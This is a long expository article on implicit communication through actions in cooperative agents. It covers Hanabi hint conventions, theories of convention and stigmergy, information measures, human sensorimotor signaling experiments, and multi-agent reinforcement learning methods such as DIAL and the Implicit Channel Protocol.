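# Implicit communication through actions in cooperative agents

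## What it means to communicate through actions

Implicit communication means passing information through actions that also serve a task, or through the traces those actions leave. It occurs among insects, people, robots and software agents, wherever one can observe another's actions or find their traces. Much of the research on artificial agents uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own.

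In a two-player card game, Ann tells Ben that his second card is red. The rules require her to point out every red card he holds, so Ben also learns that his other four cards are not red. He then successfully plays his newest card, which Ann did not point to and about which he knows almost nothing. He plays it because he and Ann share a convention that a hint of "red" means the newest card is safe to play. Foerster, Song and colleagues found in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that software agents had settled on this convention in training, and that they used "yellow" hints in the same way.

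The literal content of an action is what it reveals under the rules alone, regardless of who chose it or why. The literal content of Ann's hint is that the second card is red and the rest are not, while its conventional meaning is that the newest card is playable. The rules don't connect the two, and a hint of "blue" could have had the same conventional meaning.

### The rules of two-player Hanabi

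The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards facing away from themselves, and the team starts with eight information tokens and three lives. On each turn a player does one of the following:

- Play a card. If it is the next card that its color's stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life.
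- Discard a card, which regains one information token. Players can do this only when the team has fewer than eight.
- Give a hint, which costs one token. The player names a color or a rank and points to all of the partner's cards that match. At least one card has to match.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack also returns a token if the team has fewer than eight. A player has at most 20 actions to choose from: five plays, five discards and ten hints.

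The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. Five full stacks score 25 points. Papers differ on how they score a game in which the team loses its third life. Strict scoring, which follows the published rules, gives the team zero, while partial scoring gives it one point for each card on the stacks. Average scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scoring.

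In the card game Hanabi, hint tokens are too scarce for players to rely on the literal content of hints alone. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the color and rank of each of the 25 cards it wants to play.

### What a hint conveys beyond its literal content

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates literal content by counting cards. In its worked example, hints have narrowed one of a player's cards to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5, and the player's other cards have no hints. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 among the partner's cards and the discards. The card could therefore be any of eight remaining copies: one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and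 blue 5, and two of the blue 4. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s would fit on a stack, so the play fails with probability 5/8. If players in this position succeed much more often than three times in eight, they are probably using something that the count leaves out.

Foerster and colleagues describe literal content as what a hint would mean even if a random agent had given it. This description is very nearly right, but a random agent's hint also carries a little information about the whole hand. A hint has to match at least one card, so some hands allow fewer hints than others, and a random hinter gives each allowed hint more often when there are fewer to choose from. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated such hinters, plays failed 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal count predicted. A hinter who picks one of the partner's cards at random and names its color or rank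 does not convey this extra information.

A partner can draw more than one kind of inference from a hint beyond its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues describe a player who holds two 1s, a red one that is playable and another that is not. A teammate says "red". This does not tell the player that the red card is a 1, but the player can reason that there was little point in mentioning the card unless it was playable, especially when somebody else held a useful card that the teammate could have hinted instead. The player may even work out that the teammate chose "red" over "1" because "1" would have pointed to the unplayable card as well. These inferences require no prior agreement, only the assumption that the teammate is trying to help.

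Ben could hardly have reasoned from "your second card is red" to "play your newest card", so he needed a convention. The standard analysis of conventions is David Lewis's, from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity of behavior in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and everyone wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an incompatible alternative that everyone would have wanted to follow if the others had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

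The red hint fits most of this definition. Ann and Ben share one score, so their preferences agree, and a rule that used "blue" would have served them equally. Common knowledge is harder to apply, since it isn't obvious what it would mean for a neural network to know that its partner knows something. Philosophers have objected to requiring it of people too. Tyler Burge argued that the members of an isolated society can follow linguistic conventions while believing that theirs is the only possible language. For Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, and the participants need not be aware of it. This weaker notion suits trained agents. It treats a convention as a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content, where another regularity would have served as well. Bard and colleagues use the word similarly, for parts of a policy that work together.

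Convention and reasoning about intent are not always easy to distinguish in the data. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a partner who merely prefers to hint playable cards also makes plays succeed more often than the hints' literal content predicts, even without an arbitrary code.

### The decision problem that a team faces

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. Private information is what one agent knows or intends but its partner cannot observe. Hanabi is unusual because Ann's private information is Ben's own hand, which he cannot see.

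Researchers usually model a team in this position as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each agent receives its own observation, which generally shows only part of the world's state, and uses its policy to choose an action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The current state and the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and the team receives a single reward. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the agents may train together, and so know one another's policies, but each must act on its own observations.

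Decentralization makes this hard, since a single player who saw both hands would not need hints. A two-player game of Hanabi starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, and Hanabi has one of the largest state spaces of any Dec-POMDP benchmark, according to *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022).

Some teams also have a message channel for signals that have no other effect on the task. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, model one by splitting each agent's actions into environment actions, which change the world and the rewards, and communication actions, which are symbols that the other agent sees at the next step and that change nothing else. When sending these symbols carries no penalty, game theorists call them cheap talk.

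Hanabi has no separate channel for free-form messages. A hint uses up a turn and a token that the whole team needs, and the rules fix its literal content. Ann can convey anything else to Ben only through her choice of hint, play or discard. What that choice conveys depends on her whole policy. If she hints "red" only when his newest card is playable, he can infer that it is. If she also hints "red" whenever she has nothing better to do, the same hint in the same position is much less informative. An agent that tries a new use for a signal therefore changes what that signal means everywhere else it occurs, which is one reason ordinary trial-and-error learning is difficult here.

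### Which informative actions count as communication

An action can inform an observer even if nobody intended it to. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing. The drivers in front stopped to avoid hitting anyone. Whether they also communicated something depends on how communication is defined, and existing definitions conflict.

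The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and several colleagues developed the theory of behavioral implicit communication, which counts behavior as communication only if it has the goal or function of informing someone. *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS*, a paper on multi-agent systems that Castelfranchi wrote with Omicini, Ricci and others, applies this to an animal running from a predator. The predator learns where the prey is going, but the prey is not communicating it. The paper also describes a person picking up trash along a road who knows that someone with the same aim is watching. The other person sees this and starts on a different side. If the first person was counting on that, picking up trash was also a message, "I am cleaning here", and the two have divided the work without negotiating.

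Omicini and colleagues list three requirements for communicating through actions. The environment must let others see the action or its results. The observer must be able to interpret an ordinary practical action, or have learned a suitable reaction to it. The actor must be able to notice how its behavior affects others, so that it can come to act partly for the sake of that effect.

Under this theory, even insects and neural networks can act with a communicative purpose. A behavior can have a communicative function without anyone intending it, provided that natural selection, design or reinforcement learning favored the behavior because it informed others. The red hint therefore qualifies if training preserved it because it affected the partner's choices. That seems safe to say of a hint, but it is harder to establish for a movement that both fetches a cup and shows which cup is the robot's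 target, because both effects raise the team reward and the training record does not separate them.

Castelfranchi, Pezzulo and Tummolini (2010), in *Behavioral implicit communication (BIC)*, use "implicit" to mean non-conventional, which would exclude the red hint. Bard and colleagues use it for anything that players convey through their choice of action, including by convention. The broader sense is more practical for teams of learning agents, because nothing in training marks the point at which a habit becomes a convention.

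Research on stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, does not consider whether the traces were left on purpose. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest without anyone directing the work. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe a chain in which a configuration of the nest triggers a building action, which changes the configuration and so triggers the next action, by the same termite or any other. They also recount a 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, where each finished stage is the cue for the next. The experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. Because the hole was equivalent to the cue that normally starts a funnel, the wasp built a second one on top of the first, responding to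 the shape regardless of who had made it.

Paredes García (2026) formalizes the loop in *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems*. An agent's action *a* changes the state *m* of the shared medium to U(*m*, *a*). Another agent observes some part or aspect of the new state, and a response rule maps that observation to an action or to doing nothing. If traces fade, as pheromones do, the next state is D(U(*m*, *a*)), where D is a decay operator. The loop works without a message channel, and no term in it represents what the first agent wanted or knew. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* goes further, arguing that agents can benefit one another through a medium without being aware that the others exist.

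*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trace. In the first, the work itself is the stimulus, as when a half-built column prompts further building. In the second, a distinct marker, such as a pheromone trail, carries the information. The pheromone trail comes close to being a message because it builds nothing and carries no food, whereas the column is also part of the nest.

Descriptions of stigmergy differ on whether it is communication. Heylighen (2016) wrote in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* that termites communicate only indirectly, through their partly finished work, but in the subtitle of a later essay, in *Stigmergy*, Heylighen called the same mechanism coordination "without planning or communication". Some of the disagreement is evidently about words. Omicini and colleagues have a more substantive objection, that the usual definitions of stigmergy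 are too broad to distinguish communication from an observer drawing its own conclusions. They would count a trace as communication only when the action that left it also had the function of informing. They give the example of a sergeant crossing a minefield. His footprints are only a consequence of walking until he tells his soldiers to walk in them, after which each print also means "put your foot here".

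Lowe and colleagues set purpose aside and name two prerequisites for communication. A sender shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and a receiver shows positive listening if a message changes its behavior. The fleeing prey example meets both, since the prey's path depends on where it sees the predator, and the predator turns to follow. Lowe and colleagues concede that these definitions are very loose and that most agents able to communicate will satisfy them to some degree.

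The definitions of positive signaling and positive listening were written for messages, and they become even looser when applied to ordinary actions. Almost any competent action depends on what the agent has observed, so almost any competent action counts as positive signaling. The test for positive listening compares how the receiver behaves after a message with how it behaves after a blank, but an action has no obvious blank, and it changes the world as well as the partner's beliefs. If Ann carries a table through a doorway and Ben steps aside, he may have inferred where she is going, or he may just be making room for the table.

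Effects are a better guide than purpose for judging a finished team, because anyone with access to the agents can measure effects, whereas any claim about a trained network's purpose is a conjecture about its history. Purpose matters more to someone designing a team. Drivers who stop for a pedestrian alert others to the pedestrian only while road conditions require them to stop. An agent that acts partly to communicate, and that notices its effect on others, can change what it does when its partner looks away or misunderstands.

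### Counting information in bits

The entropy of a quantity X measures how uncertain its value is: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x. Entropy is zero when the value is certain and one bit for a fair coin flip.

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another, on average. For X and Y, it is the sum of p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

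Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]. If P is an observer's belief after seeing an action and Q is the belief before, the divergence measures how much the observer's belief changed. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

Suppose that Ben's newest card is playable one time in four, and that Ann hints "red" exactly when it is. Before she acts, the entropy of whether the card is playable is about 0.81 bits. Her action removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between her action and the card's playability is also 0.81 bits. A hint of "red" raises Ben's probability that the card is playable from 1/4 to 1, a divergence of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Any other action lowers that probability to 0. This divergence is only log₂ (4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because Ben already thought it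 75% likely that the card was not playable. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each occurs: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

These updates assume that Ben knows Ann's habit. If he does not, the mutual information between her hints and his card is still 0.81 bits, but he learns only the literal content of "red".

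## How people signal through movement in joint action

People can often read a partner's movement without first learning that partner's habits, because they reach, lift and carry in much the same way. During a shared task, people also change their movements so that a partner can predict them, which psychologists call sensorimotor communication. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, give the example of two people carrying a sofa. A push moves the sofa and also shows the other carrier which way to go.

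*Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) distinguishes three functions of communicative movements. Informing shows an observer what someone intends, as when a dance teacher exaggerates the part of a step that pupils should copy. Coordinating helps partners fit their actions together in real time. Pianists playing duets, for instance, kept together by lifting their fingers higher when they could hear less of each other. Performing aims to evoke an emotional or aesthetic response in an audience. Spectators tend to prefer dance in which the dancer's body travels farther through space, but this preference does not mean that they can predict the next step. For a working team, the relevant tests are whether a partner guesses the goal correctly and whether the partners' actions fit together in time.

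### The 2013 theory of signaling

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, proposed a formal theory of when people signal in this way and how much. It starts with the observer, who knows roughly how each possible action unfolds. For every goal *g* he has a probability distribution over trajectories, and as he watches the movement so far, *x*, he applies Bayes' rule:

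p(g | x) ∝ p(x | g) p(g)

Reaches toward two neighboring targets often begin almost identically. While they overlap, p(x | g), the probability of the observed movement x given the goal g, is about the same for both goals, so the observer's beliefs about the goal barely change.

The actor has the same internal models as the observer, so she can estimate what he would conclude from any movement she might make. To signal, she starts from the distribution of movements she would ordinarily make and discards candidates that would also be likely if she had the other goal. A weight *w* sets how strictly she does this, and at *w* = 0 she moves normally.

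Suppose Ann is about to grasp a bottle at the top or the bottom, and Ben does not know which. Partway through an ordinary reach to the top, her hand is at middle height 60% of the time and high 40% of the time. On a reach to the bottom, it is at middle height 60% of the time and low 40% of the time. Ben learns nothing from a hand at middle height, but a high hand shows that she is reaching for the top, so an ordinary reach to the top has a 40% chance of informing him at this point. If Ann discards half of the middle positions (*w* = 0.5), her hand is high 57% of the time, and if she discards all of them (*w* = 1), it is always high.

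In the theory, the penalty for signaling is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the signaling distribution from the ordinary one. Ann's first step away from her usual reach, to *w* = 0.5, raises Ben's chance of knowing by 17 percentage points for a penalty of only about 0.09 bits. Going on to *w* = 1 raises his chance by another 43 points, but it adds nearly fourteen times as much penalty, bringing the total to about 1.32 bits.

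Ann chooses the weight by simulating Ben and balancing the result against the extra effort of a detour. She estimates the probability he would assign to her true goal and compares it with the threshold at which he would commit himself. If the probability would pass the threshold without a detour, the detour is wasted effort and she should reach normally. Robot designers work with a similar trade-off. Ben does not have to realize that Ann is communicating, although he could in principle detect it because her path is not the best one for the grasp alone.

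Pezzulo and colleagues simulated two reaches that overlapped for much of their length. In the signaling version, the hand swung away from the alternative early on, then came back close to the ordinary path to reach its target. This helped a simulated observer recognize the goal sooner. When they added a third target in the center, the best path for a leftward reach depended on which alternative the observer was considering, and ruling out the center took a larger and longer deviation than ruling out the right. An actor who misjudges which alternative her partner is considering may therefore stop signaling too early.

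Pezzulo and colleagues also fitted the model to the reaches of people who led a joint grasping task. Adding signaling to the model reduced its error to nearly zero, and the fit was best when the weight *w* could change during the reach. However, a model whose weight can change at every moment can fit any curve more easily. The close fit is therefore good evidence that leaders deviated in the direction the theory predicts, but not that they did so by weighing costs against benefits. Pezzulo and colleagues left open whether *w* changed because leaders could see that followers had understood or because detours are more costly near the target. For simplicity, they also assumed that cost grows with distance from the usual movement, and did not model muscles or joints.

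*Interactional leader* (Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2015) later compared several models of repeated joint actions. Leaders used their past interactions to shape their signals, whereas followers' imitation depended more on what the leader was doing at that moment. Ann's idea of what Ben doesn't know may therefore come partly from earlier rounds. Signaling also improved the pair's later performance, a benefit left out of any calculation that covers only one reach.

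### Experiments with leaders and followers

In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues, 2013), seven pairs of strangers sat across a table from each other. Each person had to grasp a bottle-shaped object, either by its thin upper part with the fingertips or by its thick lower part with the whole hand. The leader heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The follower heard only "same" or "opposite", so had to work out from the leader's movement where to grasp. Pairs earned money for touching their objects at nearly the same moment. Nobody told them that one was leading or asked them to communicate, and they swapped roles between blocks of trials.

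The same people moved differently in the two roles. When leading, they raised their wrists higher on the way to the top and kept them lower on the way to the bottom (p = 0.001 for the interaction between role and grip). Their fingertip grips were narrower and less variable. They also reached peak speed earlier, which Sacheli and colleagues interpret as giving the partner more time to tell the two movements apart.

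A leader's movement could also interfere with the follower's. When followers had to grasp low while the leader reached high, their wrists rose, as if they were copying the leader. The more their wrists rose, the worse the pair's timing (r = −0.29). On average, though, pairs timed their touches about as well in "opposite" trials as in "same" trials, touching their objects 112 and 103 milliseconds apart, respectively.

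The experiment does not establish that the leaders exaggerated their movements, because it compared them with followers rather than with people reaching alone. A follower who does not yet know where to grasp has good reason to keep his hand near the middle, so an ordinary reach would look exaggerated by comparison. The follower also never knew the target in advance, so the experiment could not show whether leaders would have stopped signaling when it was no longer needed.

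Pezzulo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Pezzulo and Dindo in which only one partner knew the joint goal. That partner modified her actions but stopped doing so once the other's uncertainty had fallen. The theory predicts this, and it is hard to explain if people simply move more emphatically whenever they are in charge.

In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) studied pairs who tried to tap targets in synchrony when only the leader knew where the targets were. They varied how much of the leader's movement the partner could see. Leaders lifted their hands higher than usual, to a height that depended on the distance to the target, but not when part of the movement was hidden. In a second experiment, the leaders' adapted movements helped independent observers predict the target.

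### Telling a signal from a steadier movement

People can make themselves easier to work with by acting consistently. For example, when two people try to press keys simultaneously, their reaction times vary less than when they work alone. This could account for some of what looks like signaling, since a leader who moves more consistently is easier to predict even without exaggerating any movement. Reducing the variation around two different paths also makes them easier to tell apart, as exaggeration does, but only exaggeration changes the average path.

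In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) designed an experiment in which people could use either method. Sixteen pairs moved computer mice from opposite sides toward a shared target in the middle, trying to arrive together. Both people always knew the target, and both heard a tone when either of them arrived. In one condition, a partition hid each person's screen and movements from the other. In the other, they could see both. Each person also did the task alone before and after working as a pair.

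| Average | Alone, before | Together, hidden | Together, visible | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area between the path and a straight line (cm²) | 114.7 | 115.0 | 125.4 | 119.6 |
| Variability of movement time (standard deviation, ms) | 152.3 | 108.4 | 124.8 | 110.5 |
| Movement time (ms) | 704.7 | 603.1 | 659.4 | 576.1 |
| Gap between the partners' arrivals (ms) | – | 119.1 | 109.0 | – |

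Behind the partition, people's paths were no more curved than when they first worked alone, but their timing was 29% less variable. When they could see each other, their paths were 9% more curved, and their timing was more variable than behind the partition. This suggests that the extra curvature was not only a by-product of moving steadily, since it did not appear behind the partition, where movement was steadiest.

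The steadier timing is harder to interpret because practice could explain much of it. People who worked alone at the end were about as consistent as they had been behind the partition. Vesper and colleagues doubt this explanation because the pairs with the steadiest timing in the hidden condition also arrived closest together, and in their earlier work that link appeared only when people meant to synchronize. However, erratic timing would tend to push two people's arrivals apart even if they weren't trying to synchronize.

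Both people knew the target, so the curves cannot have been meant to reveal it. Vesper and colleagues think the curves conveyed when each person would arrive. If so, signaling can be useful even when a partner knows the goal, as long as something else is still uncertain. But the partition changed both whether people could be seen and whether they could see. Watching a partner's cursor might bend or slow someone's own movement without any intent to inform. An experiment in which Ann sees Ben's movements but knows that he cannot see hers would separate these explanations.

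The evidence that the curves helped is also weak. Vesper and Sevdalis later wrote that the exaggeration allowed pairs to be more synchronized, but the 10-millisecond difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Among pairs who could see each other, those with more curved paths did arrive closer together in time, but that result comes from a regression with four predictors and only 16 pairs.

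An incidental result in *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a comparison with solo movement is not enough to identify a signal. In the study, 65 people pressed one of four keys, first alone and then to tell a partner in another room which key it was. The partner was fictitious, though participants believed the partner was real and could hear the keys but not see the movement. They still raised their hands higher in the cooperative task. The extra height could not have informed anyone, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to a general effect of intending to cooperate. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, because the solo block always came first. If the partner had been able to see and the study had recorded only height, the same result would have looked like a signal.

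The best evidence for communication is therefore a change in movement that points away from the likely alternative and disappears when the partner cannot perceive it or no longer needs it. No experiment here tested all of this. Vesper and Richardson come closest, since leaders in their study adapted their movements to both the target and the partner's view, and observers could use these changes.

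### How observers work out what a change means

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each key sounded for as long as the participant held it down. The four keys were in a row, 10 to 40 centimeters from the start, and most participants communicated by holding the farther keys longer. Fifty of the 65 described this strategy afterwards. When they worked alone, they did not show this pattern and held the farthest key for the shortest time. Longer presses also varied more in duration. A partner would have had to cope with this variation, which is the opposite of moving steadily.

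Direction has no obvious scale, unlike distance. When the four keys lay in different directions at equal distances from the start, 31 participants ordered them in reading order (upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right), ten went clockwise and six went counterclockwise, so a real pair would have needed a convention. The signal was also less clear on average than it had been for distance. Holding a key down longer only conveys information, which makes it close to a message channel, whereas a higher reach toward the top of a bottle also has to end in a grasp.

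Observers face a similar problem when a movement signals a goal beyond its endpoint. A soccer player might dribble faster to show that she is preparing a long pass. Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions*, studied this with animations of a box sliding at various speeds. Fifty people, who believed that the person moving the box had tried to help them, guessed whether it was going to a near or a far target, both out of sight. For half of them, the box slid directly to its target. For the others, it stopped in the middle of the screen and vanished, and was supposed to reappear at one of the targets.

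Exaggerating the speeds made them easier to tell apart and made people's answers more consistent in both versions. When the box slid directly to the target, people generally took fast to mean far, which matches how people naturally reach. When it stopped in the middle, each person was still fairly consistent, but people disagreed with one another, and about half took fast to mean near. A second experiment showed that people could tell the speeds apart in both versions, so the disagreement was over what the speeds meant.

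In a third experiment, with 100 people, some watched direct movements before movements that stopped in the middle. When speeds were exaggerated, they were more likely to take fast to mean far than people who had seen only the movements that stopped. The size of the original disagreement is uncertain, however, because another group preferred "fast means far" even though they started with the version that had divided the others. The vanishing box is also an odd substitute for a pass or a handover, where an observer can usually see how one movement leads to the next.

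## Choosing between actions and a message channel

Designers can often give a team of robots or software agents a message channel, which may make signaling through actions unnecessary. In a problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, two controllers share one system, and the first can inform the second only by changing the system's state. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) recounts the control theorist John Doyle's argument that this problem may be artificially hard, because an engineer could install a link between the controllers.

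Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, conclude from earlier work by Ho and Chang that signaling through the system has no advantage over a message link that is noiseless, has unlimited capacity and delivers a message before the effects of an action would reach the other controller. Real links don't meet these conditions, and some teams have no link at all. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, mention harsh environments, jamming and limited energy as reasons.

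| | Message channel | Actions that also serve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Depends on the link's bandwidth and noise | Depends on how many actions the sender can afford to choose between |
| Cost to the task | None from the signal itself, but the link needs equipment, energy and computation | A turn, a resource or a less efficient movement |
| Delay | Transmission time | Time until the partner can observe the action or its result |
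| Who can observe it | Anyone on the link, or one chosen partner | Anyone who can see the action or its result |
| What both sides must know | The code | The code, or how the sender tends to act, and often the situation the sender was in |
| Training | Gradients can pass from receiver to sender | Usually trial and error, guided by the team's reward |

### The capacity of one Hanabi turn

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and it carries that much only if all the options are equally likely. A player in two-player Hanabi has at most 20 actions, so choosing one carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. This limit applies only to the choice, and a hint's literal content adds further information.

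The 20 actions are seldom all available. With eight tokens the team cannot discard, which leaves at most 15 actions, or 3.9 bits. With no tokens it cannot hint, which leaves ten, or 3.3 bits. A hint must also match at least one card in the receiver's hand, and only about one random hand in 736 allows all ten hints. The average hand contains 3.4 colors and 3.3 ranks, so it allows about 6.8 hints, or 2.8 bits. Ben cannot make full use of even those 2.8 bits, because he doesn't know which hints his hand allowed. If "blue" is the code for "discard your oldest card", Ann cannot send it when he holds no blue card.

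In Hanabi, signaling with a play or discard can hurt the team, because a failed play loses a life and a discard can remove the last copy of a card. Even so, the agents that Foerster and colleagues trained sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to inform their partner.

A single unknown card has about 4.6 bits of entropy before any other cards are visible, so even the full 4.3 bits would not be enough to identify it. Players manage because they seldom need to know a card's identity, and telling them whether it is playable takes at most one bit.

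### What the capacity costs

Ann can choose freely only among actions that serve the team about equally well. In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) describe this freedom in terms of the entropy of a policy, which they informally equate with its capacity to communicate. In their experiments, a sender received a message unrelated to its task and then performed the task while a receiver watched. They first trained a policy that scored well while keeping its actions as varied as possible. The message then determined which of these actions the sender took at each step, but the overall probability of each action stayed the same, so the sender's average score did not change.

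With this method, a sender balancing a pole on a moving cart transmitted a 256-pixel black-and-white image without error, and a sender playing the video game Pong transmitted a 484-pixel one. Both scored at or near the maximum on their tasks. When the environment replaced some of the sender's actions with random ones, the pole stayed up but the image degraded. In Pong, the image still came through, but the sender lost points.

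Both tasks evidently leave a lot of slack, since many different sequences of moves keep a pole upright. Other tasks have a single best action at each moment, and then any signal costs something. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, calculated the exchange rate for a controller that keeps a noisy system near a set point, where cost grows with the square of the error and of the control effort. If the state is a single number that both sides observe exactly, the capacity per step is

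C(V) = ½ log₂ [1 + V / (J* + c)]

where J* is the lowest achievable average cost, V is the extra cost the team will tolerate, and c is a constant that depends on the price of control effort. If effort is free, c is zero. Doubling the cost then buys half a bit per step, a 10% increase buys about 0.07 bits, and no increase buys nothing.

A message can be worth sending through actions even at a low rate if it helps with the task. In Chen and Gündüz's 2026 study, a leader and a follower steered a simulated system to a target that only the leader knew. The leader added a small signal to its control inputs that encoded the error in the follower's current estimate of the target. The follower subtracted the movement it could predict and used the remainder to update its estimate. For three targets, the total cost was close to that of a team whose follower received the target at the start over a perfect,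 free channel. When the follower did nothing, the cost was typically more than twice as high as with the perfect channel.

A stronger early signal taught the follower the target faster but performed worse overall, because it also disturbed the system. A leader's ordinary inputs already depend on the target, so a follower could learn something from them without any added signal. Chen and Gündüz did not test how much of the benefit this baseline would provide.

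### Why messages are easier to train

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) proposed two ways to train agents that had both environment actions and a message channel. In the first, a message was one more discrete choice. The sender learned about a message by sending it and seeing what reward the team got, so it learned nothing directly about the messages it had not tried.

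The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the two networks during training. The sender outputs a real number *m*, which enters the receiver's network as an input. The receiver's error *L* then depends on *m* through ordinary arithmetic, so the chain rule gives a gradient for the sender's parameters θ:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ)

If a slightly larger message value *m* would have reduced the receiver's error, training adjusts the sender's parameters to increase *m*, even though the sender never tried the larger value. After training, the agents round each message to 0 or 1.

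An environment action breaks this chain in two places. First, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Raising the value of "hint red" slightly usually doesn't change which action is picked, except at the point where "hint red" overtakes the alternatives. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch. Second, the environment turns the action into a new state by rules that the learning algorithm usually cannot differentiate. In Hanabi, for example, an agent cannot discard 1% more of a card. For this reason, Foerster and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper on Hanabi that training through the channel works only for cheap talk.

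The obstacle is smaller when actions are continuous and the designer knows the equations of the environment. Chen and Gündüz's system meets both conditions, so they could calculate how strong the leader's signal should be.

### The Implicit Channel Protocol

*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) introduces the Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP), a method for making some actions almost as easy to train as messages. ICP sets aside "scouting actions", which mainly affect what agents observe. These actions either leave the rest of the environment unchanged or all change it in the same way. Hints in Hanabi qualify because each uses one token.

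At every step, an agent either takes a regular action or sends information. If it sends information, a separate message policy picks a message, and a map shared by the whole team translates the message into a scouting action. Everyone who sees the action applies the map in reverse to recover the message, so they don't have to infer why the sender acted.

Wang and colleagues trained agents in two ways. With a random initial map, they arbitrarily assigned each message to a scouting action before training. During training, they passed gradients between agents through the messages, as in DIAL, using a sampling technique that makes discrete choices approximately differentiable. With a delayed map, agents first learned using a real message channel. The researchers then assigned the messages to scouting actions and trained the agents further without the channel.

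The delayed map can also use a code from puzzles in which people guess the color of their own hat. Suppose a Hanabi player wants to send three teammates the numbers 3, 6 and 7 respectively, where each number is between 0 and 7. She adds them and sends the remainder after division by 8, which is 0. The first teammate can see the other two hands and knows the rule that produces the numbers, so he works out the 6 and the 7 himself. He subtracts them from 0 to get −13, which leaves a remainder of 3, his own number. The other two find their numbers the same way, so one action gives each teammate three bits. The code requires each receiver to see what the sender sees about the other receivers, and it offers no gain with a single receiver.

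The experiments covered three tasks:

- In Guessing Numbers, each of three agents has a digit that only the others can see. A hint publicly reveals whether one segment of someone's digit would be lit on a seven-segment display. A correct guess earns 10 points and a hint costs 0.1.
- In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps. Each can see everyone's goal but its own. An agent can reveal a neighboring cell, which tells all the agents whether their goals are there. The team earns a point whenever an agent reaches its goal, and that agent then gets a new one.
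- The third task was four-player Hanabi.

The main baseline in the first two tasks was value decomposition, a standard training method that treats the team's expected reward as a sum of individual contributions. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with a real message channel for comparison. In Guessing Numbers, all the methods learned to guess correctly, but ICP with a random map needed about 8.6 turns per game and value decomposition about 12.4. At 0.1 points per hint, this difference changes the score by only about 0.4 points out of 30, so the result mainly shows faster communication. The advantage mattered more in Revealing Goals, where ICP scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines.

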